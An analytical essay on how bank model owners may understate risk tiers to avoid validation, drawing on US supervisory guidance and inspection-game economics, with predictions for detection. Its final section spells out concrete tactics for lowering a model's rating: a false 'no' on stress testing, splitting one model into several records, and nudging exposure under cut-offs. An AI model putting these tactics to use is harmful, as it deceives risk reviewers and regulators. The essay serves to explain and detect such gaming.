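# Understating model risk tiers in banks to avoid validation, and what it predicts for AI developers

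## How banks tier models and what a lower tier saves

In model risk tiering, a bank sorts its quantitative models into tiers by the harm each could do if it were wrong or if staff misused it. The tier determines how much independent checking a model gets. Tier 1 usually holds the riskiest models, and lower tiers get less checking. The people who run a model often supply the facts that determine its tier, and a high tier means more work for them, so they can gain by making the model look less important than it is. Under-tiering means giving a model a lower tier than its features warrant, on purpose or by mistake. Under some AI laws and AI developers' own safety policies, developers similarly rate their own systems, and the rating determines what scrutiny follows.

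### Models and the people who check them

In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates for use in decisions. A mortgage default model, for example, might use a borrower's income, credit history and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house to estimate the probability that the borrower will stop paying. A lender can use that estimate to approve or refuse the loan, set the interest rate, and decide how much money to set aside for losses. If the estimate is too low, the bank charges too little interest and holds too little in reserve, and it may not discover the error until house prices fall.

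US regulators call this danger model risk. Their first full guidance on it, issued in April 2011, is known as SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the same text in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists two main sources of the risk. A model may contain errors, or a bank may use a sound model for a purpose it wasn't designed for. For example, a loan-default model built on data from salaried borrowers could work well for years and still be inaccurate when a bank applies it to self-employed landlords.

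Banks commonly divide responsibility for such risks among three "lines". The first line is the business that takes the risk, here the mortgage division. It usually includes the model owner, the person or unit answerable for the model and its use. The second line is an independent risk function, which at a large bank will include a model risk management group. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two.

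The second line relies mainly on validation, an independent review of whether a model is sound, performs as expected and stays within its limits. A validator of the mortgage model would question the choice of variables and data, test whether small changes in the inputs change the predictions sharply, and compare predicted defaults with actual ones over a period that the developers had not used to build the model. Under the 2011 text, a bank whose validators find significant deficiencies should stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until someone fixes them. For the model's owner, validation therefore takes time and can also restrict or stop the model's use.

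Regulators want this review to amount to "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. They do not expect the business to provide it unaided. The FDIC text cautions that model users are less likely to question an outcome that works to their advantage, and may wrongly take favourable results so far as a sign that model risk is low. The second error is an honest mistake, but it would lower a model's tier just as deliberate understatement would.

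### Why banks tier, and what the tier changes

A large US bank is likely to have several hundred models, or even thousands, and supervisors have expected some oversight of every one. *Model risk tiering*, by Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, is the most detailed public account of how banks manage this. It is a good source on how tiering tools work but weak evidence of how common any practice is, because it draws on the three consultants' own experience, including time as banking supervisors, rather than on a survey. It also predates the 2026 revision of the US guidance.

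Kiritz and colleagues describe one institution that tried to do without tiers. Its large validation unit held every model to a single high standard and was soon overwhelmed, and late validations significantly impeded the business. To cut the workload, the model risk unit then tried to exclude all non-statistical models from its framework, which led to trouble with supervisors over judgement-based models for money-laundering controls and stress testing (the exercise in which a bank estimates its losses in a hypothetical crisis). Kiritz and colleagues suspect that the single standard also left significant numbers of low-risk models unreported. If they are right, uniform strictness gave staff a reason to hide models, so abolishing tiers would not remove the incentive to escape validation.

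With tiers, a bank can vary most of what it does to a model:

- the breadth, depth, priority and frequency of validation;
- the documentation that developers must write and validators must review;
- the range of tests, such as back-testing against actual outcomes, benchmarking against other models, and checks of sensitivity and stability;
- checks that programmers have implemented the model correctly;
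- the extent of monitoring once the model is in use.

A lower tier saves a model's owner some work. Kiritz and colleagues don't quantify the saving in money or staff time, but they report behaviour that suggests it matters. Owners and developers often ask for a model to be assigned a tier before or during development so that they can work to the standard that tier requires. Moving a model already in use to a higher tier may mean significant extra work for owners, developers and risk managers.

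Of the items on the list, only priority can work against the owner of a low-tier model. A bank that validates its riskiest models first may leave a low-tier model waiting, and the owner gains from the delay only if the bank lets the model run in the meantime.

### Decision trees and scorecards

Most firms assign tiers with a formal tool, and three or four tiers are typical. A few firms use a decision tree. Kiritz and colleagues reproduce a three-step tree that Mankotia and Joshi published in 2013. An analyst checks whether the model measures risk, price or value; whether it serves critical decisions or regulatory or financial reporting; and whether the exposure, measured as the notional value of the business the model covers, exceeds a threshold.

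| Measures risk, price or value | Serves critical decisions or reporting | Exposure | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not considered | Not considered | Low |
| Yes | No | Below threshold | Low |
| Yes | No | Above threshold | Moderate |
| Yes | Yes | Below threshold | Moderate |
| Yes | Yes | Above threshold | High |

The mortgage default model measures risk, so it passes the first step. If it feeds the loss allowance in the bank's published accounts and covers a large portfolio, it is in the high tier. If the owner describes the same model, with its code unchanged, as an aid to internal planning, it drops to the moderate tier.

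Scorecards are more common. They adapt an idea from credit analysis, where a lender considers both how likely a borrower is to default and how much the lender would lose. For a model, the bank considers how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure would do. The sample scorecard in the paper has four factors: the dollar exposure, the model's use in anti-money-laundering work or in financial or board reporting, its complexity, and an operational factor that covers the number of users and whether the model runs on an end-user tool such as a spreadsheet. The weighted total of these factors determines the tier, using fixed cut-offs. Two overrides apply, as any model for capital stress testing goes to tier 1 whatever its score, and the head of model risk management can add points.

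Both tools still require judgement. Book value is easy to look up, but banks would like to know how far a model error could distort the final result, which firms find surprisingly hard to estimate. When experts try to work out the worst case, it often turns out to be very large or very hard to quantify. Many firms use simpler measures instead and lose useful information.

Most tiering tools rate inherent risk, the risk before any controls, rather than residual risk, the risk after them. One reason is that if good oversight lowered a model's tier, the lower tier would reduce the oversight, and the next review would raise the tier again. Rating inherent risk also prevents model owners from seeking a lower tier by arguing that their controls are excellent.

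Tiers are also relative: they rank a model against the rest of the same firm's inventory. As a rule of thumb, Kiritz and colleagues consider a tier too narrow if it holds fewer than about 10% of the models, and a higher tier too broad if it holds more than about 30–40%. First attempts at a scorecard frequently put too many models in the top tier, and its developers then adjust it. This can move many models to lower tiers even though no owner has misdescribed anything. Anyone looking for under-tiering in a bank's records has to allow for this, because ordinary recalibration can also shrink tier 1.

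### Who supplies the facts

The model risk group usually designs and runs the tiering tool, but model owners and their staff generally have primary responsibility for collecting and maintaining the data that go into it. They may have to get some of the answers from the model's users. The risk group may send out a questionnaire. Respondents generally certify their answers on a "best efforts" basis and recertify them each year or whenever the model or its uses change.

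An owner who signs a best-efforts certificate vouches for having tried to give the right answers, which is weaker than vouching that the answers are right. According to Kiritz and colleagues, some firms go further and require owners to attest that the facts behind the tier are accurate, but they don't report what proportion of firms do this.

The risk group should review the answers for completeness and reasonableness. Its head generally has the final say on the tier, though owners can contest it and escalate the dispute. Some banks let the head move a model up from the tool's result but never down, which makes sense if the worry is pressure from the business. Most firms re-examine tiers at least once a year. However, reviewers can test an answer only against what they already know or can look up. They can find the size of a mortgage book in the bank's ledgers, but only the people involved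 may know that a team in another division has begun to rely on the model's output. Kiritz and colleagues add that a central group at a very large global firm may find it difficult or impossible to know the whole inventory well enough to notice material inconsistencies.

Wrong answers can be honest mistakes. Respondents tend to read the same question differently, however carefully the risk group drafts it, and the group can spend a lot of time following up with them. A tier that turns out to be too low is therefore evidence of a bad input, but showing a motive takes further evidence.

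### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC, which supervises national banks) replaced the 2011 text with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance is shorter and leaves more to each bank's judgment, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it.

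The definition of a model is narrower than it was in 2011. The regulators then counted any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates, even where the inputs were partly or wholly expert judgement. The new definition requires a model to be "complex" and drops the word "mathematical". It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The regulators give no measure of complexity. A tool outside the definition needs no tier at all under the guidance, which saves more than a drop from tier 1 to tier 2. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) advises banks to reassess their inventories for this reason. Kiritz and colleagues had mentioned anecdotal evidence of firms that ran into severe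 regulatory trouble because they failed to validate simple but highly risky models. Some such models may now be out of scope.

SR 26-2 also defines materiality, which the 2011 text had left vague, as a combination of exposure and purpose. Exposure is the significance of the model's output to the bank's decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Purpose is qualitative, and a model that helps to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally ranks above one that does neither. Overall model risk depends on materiality and, separately, on inherent risk, which includes complexity and data quality.

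A bank may deem a model immaterial based on the model's exposure and purpose. The bank may then only have to identify the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. Orrick describes this lighter treatment as suited to immaterial models with low inherent risk. Requiring low inherent risk is prudent, but the Federal Reserve does not state that condition in its passage on immaterial models. On the wording alone, a bank could treat a complex model with many doubtful assumptions as immaterial because the portfolio is small. The bank makes this decision itself, with no instruction on who inside it should supply the facts.

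Other expectations have loosened too. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas under the new text the timing and frequency of validation vary with the model. Banks are still generally expected to validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need can justify using it first, with extra controls. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks whose models are unusually numerous or complex. Orrick contrasts this with an earlier threshold of $1 billion, which came from the FDIC's adoption of the 2011 text and applied only to banks the FDIC supervises.

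The regulators now only briefly mention the conflict of interest between those who build models and those who check them. They write that clear roles and accountability are useful partly because of potential conflicts, such as misaligned incentives between development and validation groups. In 2011 they went into more detail, with passages on separate reporting lines, pay tied to the quality of validation, and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers. They now state that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on organisational structure. That is true, but rigour is much harder for an outsider to verify than a separate reporting line, which is visible on an organisation chart.

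### Generative AI and later guidance

A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because both are new and changing quickly. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the regulators planned to issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". By December 2026 there was no clear sign that they had done so. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request, about how the FDIC inspects banks' information technology.

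Two other documents partly filled the gap. In September the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin with a framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, and the framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

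In that framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of its failure, the agency it is given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework has four illustrative tiers. Real-time credit decisions belong in Tier 1, the critical tier, and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). For a mortgage lender, the line between these two tiers seems to depend largely on how much the human underwriter really decides. The lending business is best placed to describe the underwriter's role, and it can do so in whichever way suits it.

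The OCC has not made this a requirement. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework has no mandatory scoring formula or fixed set of controls for each tier, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. US banks therefore have wide discretion over how they rate both their traditional models and their AI systems, and much of the information behind a rating comes from people with a stake in the result.

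## Theory: when understating a tier pays

An owner with a stake in a model's tier won't necessarily understate the model's importance. Whether the owner gains by doing so depends on what they know that the second line doesn't, how much extra work the higher tier brings, and who bears the consequences if the model goes wrong. Economists have studied similar problems for decades, mostly with tax returns and speeding drivers, and much of what they found applies to banks.

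### Where the incentive comes from

The owner of the mortgage default model knows who relies on its output, but the second line has to spend staff time to find out. Economists call this costly verification. If the second line could look up every use of every model without spending staff time, owners would gain nothing from a false answer.

Tiers also make the burden rise in steps. In Kiritz and colleagues' sample scorecard, a model enters tier 2 at 50 points and tier 1 at 80. A model with 80 points is hardly riskier than one with 79, but it must meet all the tier 1 requirements. The scorecard sorts the number of users into four grades worth 1.25 points each, so an owner who reports one grade too low turns 80 points into 78.75 and gets a light review instead of a full validation. If the burden rose smoothly with the score, the same answer would reduce it very little.

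The owner gets that saving now, while most of the harm from a bad model comes later and falls on other people. House prices, for example, may not fall until years after the head of the mortgage division has collected several bonuses, and the bank's shareholders and customers will then share the loss. Kiritz and colleagues mention AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm that the US securities regulator found had concealed an error in a model. The firm paid $217 million in restitution to clients and a $25 million fine, and lost most of the assets it managed. That case involved a hidden error rather than an understated tier, and the firm was eventually harmed. But a loss to the firm deters a model owner only to the extent that the owner expects to share it.

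### The payoff condition

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which people make if they expect more utility from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The same reasoning applies to a model owner filling in a tiering questionnaire. The following example uses invented figures.

Suppose a model belongs in tier 1, and a full validation costs its owner B = $200,000 in fees and delay. For simplicity, a low-tier model costs its owner nothing. If the owner understates the tier, the second line catches it with probability p, and the owner then pays B plus a penalty F = $100,000.

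An honest owner pays B. An owner who understates pays p(B + F) on average. Understating therefore pays when

p(B + F) < B, or p < B/(B + F).

With these figures, the threshold is two thirds. If the second line catches half of all false claims, an owner who understates expects to pay $150,000, a saving of $50,000. Rearranging the condition shows that a penalty of B(1 − p)/p would remove the gain when the chance of detection is p.

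| Chance of detection | Penalty that removes the gain |
|---|---|
| 90% | about $22,000 |
| 67% | $100,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 |
| 25% | $600,000 |
| 10% | $1,800,000 |

If F is zero, the only consequence of detection is a corrected tier. The threshold becomes B/B, which is 1, so understating pays unless detection is certain. An owner who gets caught pays only the $200,000 that honesty would have cost anyway, and otherwise saves it. Correcting the tier without adding a penalty is like convicting someone and imposing no further punishment, and Becker observed that societies generally don't consider conviction sufficient punishment in itself.

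F can take forms other than a fine, though. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) counts the form of the sanction among the basic questions of the subject. A bank can cut the owner's bonus, record an audit finding against the owner, or suspend the model until someone validates it. Suspension could hurt a good deal if the business depends on the model. But an owner whom the second line catches after two years has still put off validation for two years. So F is probably above zero in most banks, but it may be small, and the owner's choice depends on their own estimate of it.

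Becker also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment affects the number of offences more than changing the size of the punishment. He added that none of the prominent theories helped explain why. In the tiering case, the reason is that detection costs the owner B as well as F, and a larger penalty raises only F. If the chance of detection is one in three, the expected cost of understating is $100,000. Doubling the chance raises that to $200,000, while doubling the penalty raises it only to about $133,000.

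### The checker's side

So far p has been a fixed number, like the chance of rain, which doesn't change when people stay at home. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that treating a probability as fixed is a mistake when it depends on another person's choices. Police who find no speeding drivers, for example, have a reason to do something else. Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

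Suppose the second line spends K = $20,000 to check a low-tier claim, a check always uncovers the truth, and catching a false claim saves L = $400,000 in expected losses. If a share s of low-tier claims is false, a check saves sL on average, so it is worth making only if s exceeds K/L, or 5%.

If every owner told the truth, checks would be a waste of money and the second line would stop making them. Owners could then understate without being caught. Once more than 5% of low-tier claims were false, checking would be worth the money again, and the second line would check every claim until owners returned to honesty. The stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium. Here the second line checks two thirds of low-tier claims and 5% of low-tier claims are false, and at those rates neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

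| Change to the example | Low-tier claims that are false | Low-tier claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 67% |
| Penalty F doubles to $200,000 | 5% | 50% |
| Burden B doubles to $400,000 | 5% | 80% |
| Cost of a check K halves to $10,000 | 2.5% | 67% |
| Saving L halves to $200,000 | 10% | 67% |

The second row shows a counterintuitive result: a heavier penalty reduces checking but does not change the share of false claims. Tsebelis proved this for speeding and extended it to regulated firms and hierarchies. When the fine goes up, drivers slow down, the police notice and enforce less, and drivers return to speeding as often as before. He concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitor's payoffs. In the table, only changes in K and L affect the share of false claims.

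His empirical support for this was indirect. He noted that researchers had established an effect for the frequency of enforcement but not for the size of penalties, and he cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found the evidence for deterrence insufficient. A lack of clear evidence is weak support for the claim that the effect is zero. The theorem is better read as a warning about what happens when the monitor can choose to check less often.

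*The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) presents a model closer to tiering, because the taxpayer files a report before the tax agency decides whether to audit. The agency has no reason to audit anyone who reports a high income, just as a second line has little reason to doubt an owner who volunteers for tier 1. In equilibrium, the false share of low-income reports equals the cost of an audit divided by what the agency gains from catching a false one, which is the K/L result again. The difference is that the agency counts the fine as revenue, so a heavier fine makes audits more worthwhile and reduces false reports. A bank's second line doesn't normally collect penalties, so Tsebelis's conclusion fits it better, unless the bank rewards reviewers for what they catch.

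Even if only 5% of low-tier claims are false, they can cover a large share of a bank's riskiest models, because most low-tier claims are true. Suppose a bank has 100 models, of which 20 belong in tier 1. If low-tier claims are made for the other 80 and for four of the tier 1 models, about 5% of the 84 claims are false, but those four are a fifth of the bank's riskiest models.

Graetz and colleagues also allowed for "habitual compliers", who report truthfully whatever the odds of being caught. A dishonest owner may run the least risk in a bank where nearly everyone else is honest. Suppose that only two of the 20 owners with tier 1 models would ever lie. Then at most two of 82 low-tier claims are false, and a check saves just under $10,000 on average, less than its $20,000 cost. The second line therefore makes no checks, and both dishonest owners always go undetected. The tax model has the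 same equilibrium. When strategic taxpayers are few or audits are expensive, the agency audits nobody and every strategic filer with a high income understates it.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The least realistic assumption is that checks are perfect. If a check uncovers only half of false claims, p can't rise above 50% even if the second line checks everything. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so every strategic owner understates. A heavier penalty does help here, because once F exceeds $200,000 the threshold falls below 50% and the second line can deter owners again. A heavier penalty also helps when the budget is tight. With money for 30 checks and up to 100 low-tier claims to examine, the second line has no spare checks to cut when the bank raises the penalty.

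The second line could also announce a rate of checks and give up the option to lower it later. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of this field, covers this kind of commitment by an inspector under the name "leadership". If bank policy fixed the rate slightly above two thirds, no owner would gain by lying. In the 100-model bank, those checks would cost about $1.07 million. Without the commitment, checks cost about $1.12 million, and undetected false claims cost another $560,000.

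Commitment is cheaper, but it requires the head of the second line to spend over a million dollars on checks that find nothing, and to defend that spending at budget time. Graetz and colleagues thought such commitments were not credible in tax enforcement. Once returns are filed, the agency does better by departing from its announced audit policy, and taxpayers expect it to do so. A bank is more likely to keep its commitment because internal audit can test whether the second line made the checks its policy requires.

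Owners and reviewers also meet more than once. *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990) is a later exchange on the theory, in which Bianco objected that the police and the public play a repeated game, which a one-shot model misses. The objection seems right for banks, though repetition could make understating either less or more attractive. An owner caught understating the tier of one of their 30 low-tier models may have to justify the other 29. If each takes $5,000 of staff time, that costs $145,000, more than the penalty in the example, and the owner's reputation also suffers. But a reviewer has reason to avoid a fight with someone whose cooperation they will need next month. The two can settle into a habit in which the reviewer doesn't press and the owner doesn't complain about late validations.

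Charging model owners for validation affects both their incentive to understate a tier and the second line's incentive to check. Suppose that $120,000 of the owner's $200,000 is validation fees and the rest is the cost of delay. If the bank abolishes the fees and funds validation from the second line's budget, the owner's threshold falls from 67% to 44%, so less checking is enough to deter understatement. However, each false claim the second line catches now costs it $120,000 in extra work. Its net gain from a catch drops to $280,000, so the equilibrium share of false claims rises from 5% to about 7%.

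The most direct remedy is to make owners bear model losses. If $100,000 of the $400,000 expected loss from an undetected false claim fell on the owner, the threshold would drop from two thirds to one half. If the owner's share were $200,000, understating would not pay even with no checks, because the owner would expect to lose as much as validation costs. This works only if the owner is still at the bank when the loss occurs. An owner who expects to change jobs within two years can discount most of a loss that takes five years to appear. A mortgage division also earns money by using its model early and widely, so the bank would have to weigh the charge for losses against the rewards it already pays for volume.

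### When the second line also prefers a low tier

In an inspection game, the inspector wants to find violations, but the second line may not. Each model it moves up to tier 1 gives its own staff another full validation to do. If they are already behind, this adds to a backlog that senior managers and examiners can see, whereas a model in too low a tier doesn't appear on any list of overdue work. The institution that validated every model to one high standard shows how strong this pressure can get.

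L in the equilibrium is therefore the saving from a catch as valued by the people who decide whether to check. The bank may save $400,000 from a catch while its reviewers, who don't share in the bank's losses, behave as if it were worth $80,000. More than 25% of low-tier claims would then have to be false before a check seemed worthwhile to them. In the 100-model bank, at most 20% can be false, even if all 20 owners of tier 1 models lie. The reviewers would never check, so every strategic owner would understate.

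Pressure for a "reasonable" spread across tiers also encourages banks to understate them. Kiritz and colleagues concede that a crowded top tier isn't necessarily wrong, but they advise firms setting tiers for the first time not to accept one unless they use very few models for many purposes. This is sensible advice for spotting a scorecard that fails to distinguish between models, but a bank that has many risky models would have to move some of them down to follow it.

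A new scorecard can also preserve old understatement. Firms that already have tiers often calibrate the scorecard to reproduce them, sometimes by regression, because this limits extra work and helps staff accept the result. Kiritz and colleagues recommend this calibration only where some confidence in the existing tiers is justified. If owners had understated a class of models for years, a regression on those tiers would build the understatement into the scorecard's official weights.

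### Reasons to rate a model too high

Owners and reviewers also have a reason to avoid understating a tier. If a low-tier model fails, an examiner can ask who assigned the tier, but hardly anyone asks who wasted a validation on a model that turned out to be harmless. Suppose an owner or reviewer sees a 25% chance of being criticized for giving a borderline model a low tier, and estimates that the criticism would cost their career $1 million. The expected cost is $250,000, which exceeds the $200,000 burden of validation, so they will choose tier 1.

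Supervisors can add to over-tiering. Kiritz and colleagues note that the rule that puts every stress-testing model in tier 1 may start as a suggestion from examiners. Models also tend to keep high ratings, because staff may feel that a later move to a lower tier devalues the work they have already done. Over-tiering looks prudent but uses up validators' time, which leaves less for checking whether other models belong in low tiers. A bank can therefore have too many models in tier 1 and several dangerous ones below it.

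Banks presumably fear criticism less when supervisors promise to criticize less. In April 2026, regulators said they won't fault a bank solely for departing from their guidance. This should reduce over-tiering, but it should also remove some of what discourages under-tiering.

### Intent, disagreement and drift

A model's tier can be too low because of deliberate understatement, honest disagreement or drift. In deliberate understatement, the owner knows a fact that would raise the tier and withholds or misstates it. In honest disagreement, both sides know the same facts but weigh them differently. In drift, the rating was right when the bank assigned it, but the model's use or exposure has since grown. Kiritz and colleagues describe disagreement and drift at some length but don't allege deliberate understatement.

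Disagreements arise mainly over questions that can't be settled by looking up a fact, such as how much a model contributes to the bank's regulatory capital. Kiritz and colleagues report that disputes over such estimates can be very hard to resolve. Tiers also depend on which models are compared. A bank that ranks all its models together may put most of those in a small foreign subsidiary in the lower tiers, and the foreign supervisor may consider those tiers too low even if it agrees with the bank on every fact about the models.

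A tier can become too low through drift, without anyone deciding to understate it. Users may adopt a model more enthusiastically than its developers expected, or the business it covers may grow quickly. The mortgage model might start in a pilot with $50 million of loans and cover $5 billion three years later. If nobody reviews the tier, it stays where it was. It is no longer just drift when the owner recertifies the old answers knowing that they are out of date. The owner's knowledge on the date of that certificate then matters more than the facts at the time the bank first rated the model.

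Each of these causes needs a different remedy. Penalties and unannounced checks make sense against deliberate understatement. For drift, a bank needs a prompt to review the tier when exposure crosses a threshold, and for disagreement it needs someone with authority to decide. Penalizing honest errors would be counterproductive, because owners of borderline models would protect themselves by claiming tier 1. The payoff condition also doesn't capture owners who sincerely believe the convenient answer. A penalty for lying won't deter them, because they don't think they are lying, but a check will still catch the error.

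### Predictions

If owners understate strategically, a scorecard with a cut-off at 80 should have too many models scoring 78 or 79 and too few scoring 80 or 81. Economists call this pattern bunching, and they have looked for similar distortions in the risk figures that banks report to supervisors. Bunching alone isn't proof, since the scorecard's designers may have seen the scores before choosing the cut-off and put it in a natural gap. Moving the cut-off provides a better test, because strategic scores should then gather just below the new cut-off, while honest scores should stay roughly where they were.

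If owners are shading their answers strategically, they should shade those that the second line can't easily verify, such as how heavily a committee relies on the model, and not those it can, such as the portfolio's book value. If the verifiable answers bunch just as much, the scorecard's design is probably the cause.

Independent re-rating is another way to test for deliberate understatement. Honest disagreement should move about as many models up as down, unless fear of criticism had already pushed the original ratings up. Deliberate understatement should produce mostly upward moves, many of them for models close to a tier boundary. Drift also produces upward moves when business is growing, so the comparison is fairest for models whose exposure and uses haven't changed since the last rating.

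If this theory is right, more owners will claim low tiers for similar models when validation becomes more burdensome, such as when a bank starts charging owners for it or the queue lengthens. Claimed tiers should also be lower in businesses where model losses take years to appear and staff turnover is high.

The best way to test the inspection game is to change the penalty. If a bank raises the penalty for false answers and lets the second line decide how much to check, Tsebelis's theorem implies that false answers will fall at first, then return to their old level as checking declines. If policy fixes the rate of checks, the fall should last. A bank could see whether the fall lasted, and whether checking declined, by re-rating a random sample of low-tier models each year and recording how many checks the second line made.

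## Ways to lower a model's rating

A tiering tool rates a model based on answers about it, so an owner who wants a lower tier has to change one of those answers or keep the model away from the tool. Some answers affect the tier far more than others. A false count of users rarely changes it, but a false "no" about stress testing can be enough to change it.

### What each answer is worth

On the sample scorecard from Kiritz and colleagues, a model can score up to 100 points before adjustments, and the cut-offs are 50 for tier 2 and 80 for tier 1. Of the four factors, exposure and regulatory use each depend on a single answer. Complexity depends on several, including the number of variables, whether the algorithm or product is new, and whether the model exchanges results with other models. The operational factor adds 5 points if the model runs on an end-user tool such as a spreadsheet, and up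 to 5 more for its number of users.

Kiritz and colleagues score three sample models. The first runs on an end-user tool and falls in the second of four grades for users, so its operational score is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. The second scores 59 in total, which would normally put it in tier 2, but it goes to tier 1 automatically because the bank uses it for capital stress testing. The third scores 33, and the head of model risk management adds 10 points, but it stays in tier 3 at 43.

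Both adjustments can only raise a model's tier. The head can add up to 50 points, enough to lift the third model into tier 1, but needs some reason to doubt the score. An owner gains most by falsifying the stress-testing answer. If the second model's owner answers "no", the model drops to tier 2 whatever else is true of it. Understating the number of users lowers the score by at most 3.75 points.

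Many banks use a decision tree instead of a scorecard. Kiritz and colleagues found scorecards more common, but in the survey for PwC's *Model Risk Management in 2024* (2024), more than two thirds of institutions used trees. The tree that Mankotia and Joshi published ignores complexity and the number of users, so an owner has fewer answers to shade, but a single yes-or-no answer can move a model by a whole tier.

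### Splitting one model into several

Splitting means recording one model as several smaller ones. For example, a simplified scorecard with invented weights gives up to 40 points for exposure, 30 for complexity, 20 for regulatory use and 10 for operations. The cut-offs are again 50 and 80. A model gets 10 points for exposure below $1 billion, 20 from $1 billion, 30 from $5 billion and 40 from $10 billion.

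Suppose a bank uses its mortgage default model to price $12 billion of loans, but not for any regulatory purpose. The model's owner could record it as one model or as separate models for different regions.

| Record | Exposure | Regulatory use | Complexity | Operations | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, $12 billion | 40 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 60 | 2 |
| Each of two models, $6 billion | 30 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 50 | 2 |
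| Each of three models, $4 billion | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 3 |

With three records, every part of the model is in tier 3, though the bank still prices the same loans with the same formula. If the formula underestimates defaults, it does so for all $12 billion. The split lowers the rating because the scorecard rates each record separately and nobody adds the exposures back together. If the model also fed the bank's financial reports, it would score 80 points as one record and be in tier 1, while each third would score 60 and be in tier 2.

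When a model is near a cut-off, its owner can lower its rating by moving a small share of its loans to another record. A model that covers $5.2 billion scores 30 + 0 + 15 + 5 = 50 and is in tier 2. If the owner records $300 million of those loans under a separate model, the main record covers $4.9 billion and drops to 40 points, and both records are in tier 3.

Splitting a model into several records adds questionnaires and reviews, so it doesn't always save money. If a tier 2 review costs the owner $90,000 and a tier 3 review costs $20,000, replacing one tier 2 record with three tier 3 records saves $30,000. If a tier 3 review costs $35,000, the same split costs $15,000 more than keeping one record. Splitting therefore saves the most where the lowest tier gets almost no review.

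The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance describes sound practice as assessing model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, and it mentions models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority takes a similar view. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which applies to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models, calls for a firm-wide inventory that shows how models depend on one another. A bank could use such an inventory to find that three records share one formula. But neither regulator, in discussing aggregate risk, tells banks to raise each record's tier as a result. A bank can adopt that rule itself by giving all records with the same code and data the exposure score of the whole group. Each third of the mortgage model would then get 40 points for exposure and return to tier 2.

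Owners can also split a large change to a model into small steps. *PS6/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority's response to comments on the draft principles, warned that a series of minor recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody had tested. EU rules on banks' capital models prohibit splitting a material change for much the same reason.

### When separate models are justified

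Banks often have good reasons to build several models. A salaried homeowner's ability to repay depends mainly on keeping a job, while a landlord's depends on rents and vacancies. A lender with data on both groups may predict defaults better with two models than with one, and each may need different variables. Loans in two countries may also need different models because the bankruptcy laws differ.

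Separate ratings can also raise a tier. Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), explained in the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23* that a subsidiary should rate its parent's models on a standalone basis because the parent's rating may not reflect the risk to the subsidiary. A model that covers 2% of a global group's loans could cover most of the loans in its Canadian subsidiary.

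The number of models also depends on how a bank builds them. Kiritz and colleagues observe that a firm that reuses a few models widely will have fewer models, and a larger share of them will be high-risk, than a firm that tends to build a new model for each use. Two banks with the same business could therefore have quite different shares of models in tier 1 even if neither had split a model to avoid validation.

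A useful test is whether an error in one model would have to be corrected in the others. If developers used different data and methods for each model, a failure in one may not affect the others, and the exposure to a single failure is $4 billion. If all three run the same code with the same coefficients, it is $12 billion. One method fitted separately to three populations is harder to classify. Bad data from one region would affect only that region's model, but a flaw in the method would affect all three. A bank could reasonably validate the method once, at the tier for $12 billion, and review the three fitted versions at a lower tier.

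### Understating exposure and users

An owner can also leave the model whole and report a smaller exposure by choosing a different measure of size, without necessarily making up a number. The Prudential Regulation Authority's examples of size measures include exposure, book or market value, and the number of customers, and these can differ widely. An interest-rate swap on $1 billion may have a market value close to zero when it is signed. Mankotia and Joshi's tree uses notional exposure, so it would count the $1 billion. The sample scorecard uses current book or market value, so it could record a very small exposure for a model that prices such swaps.

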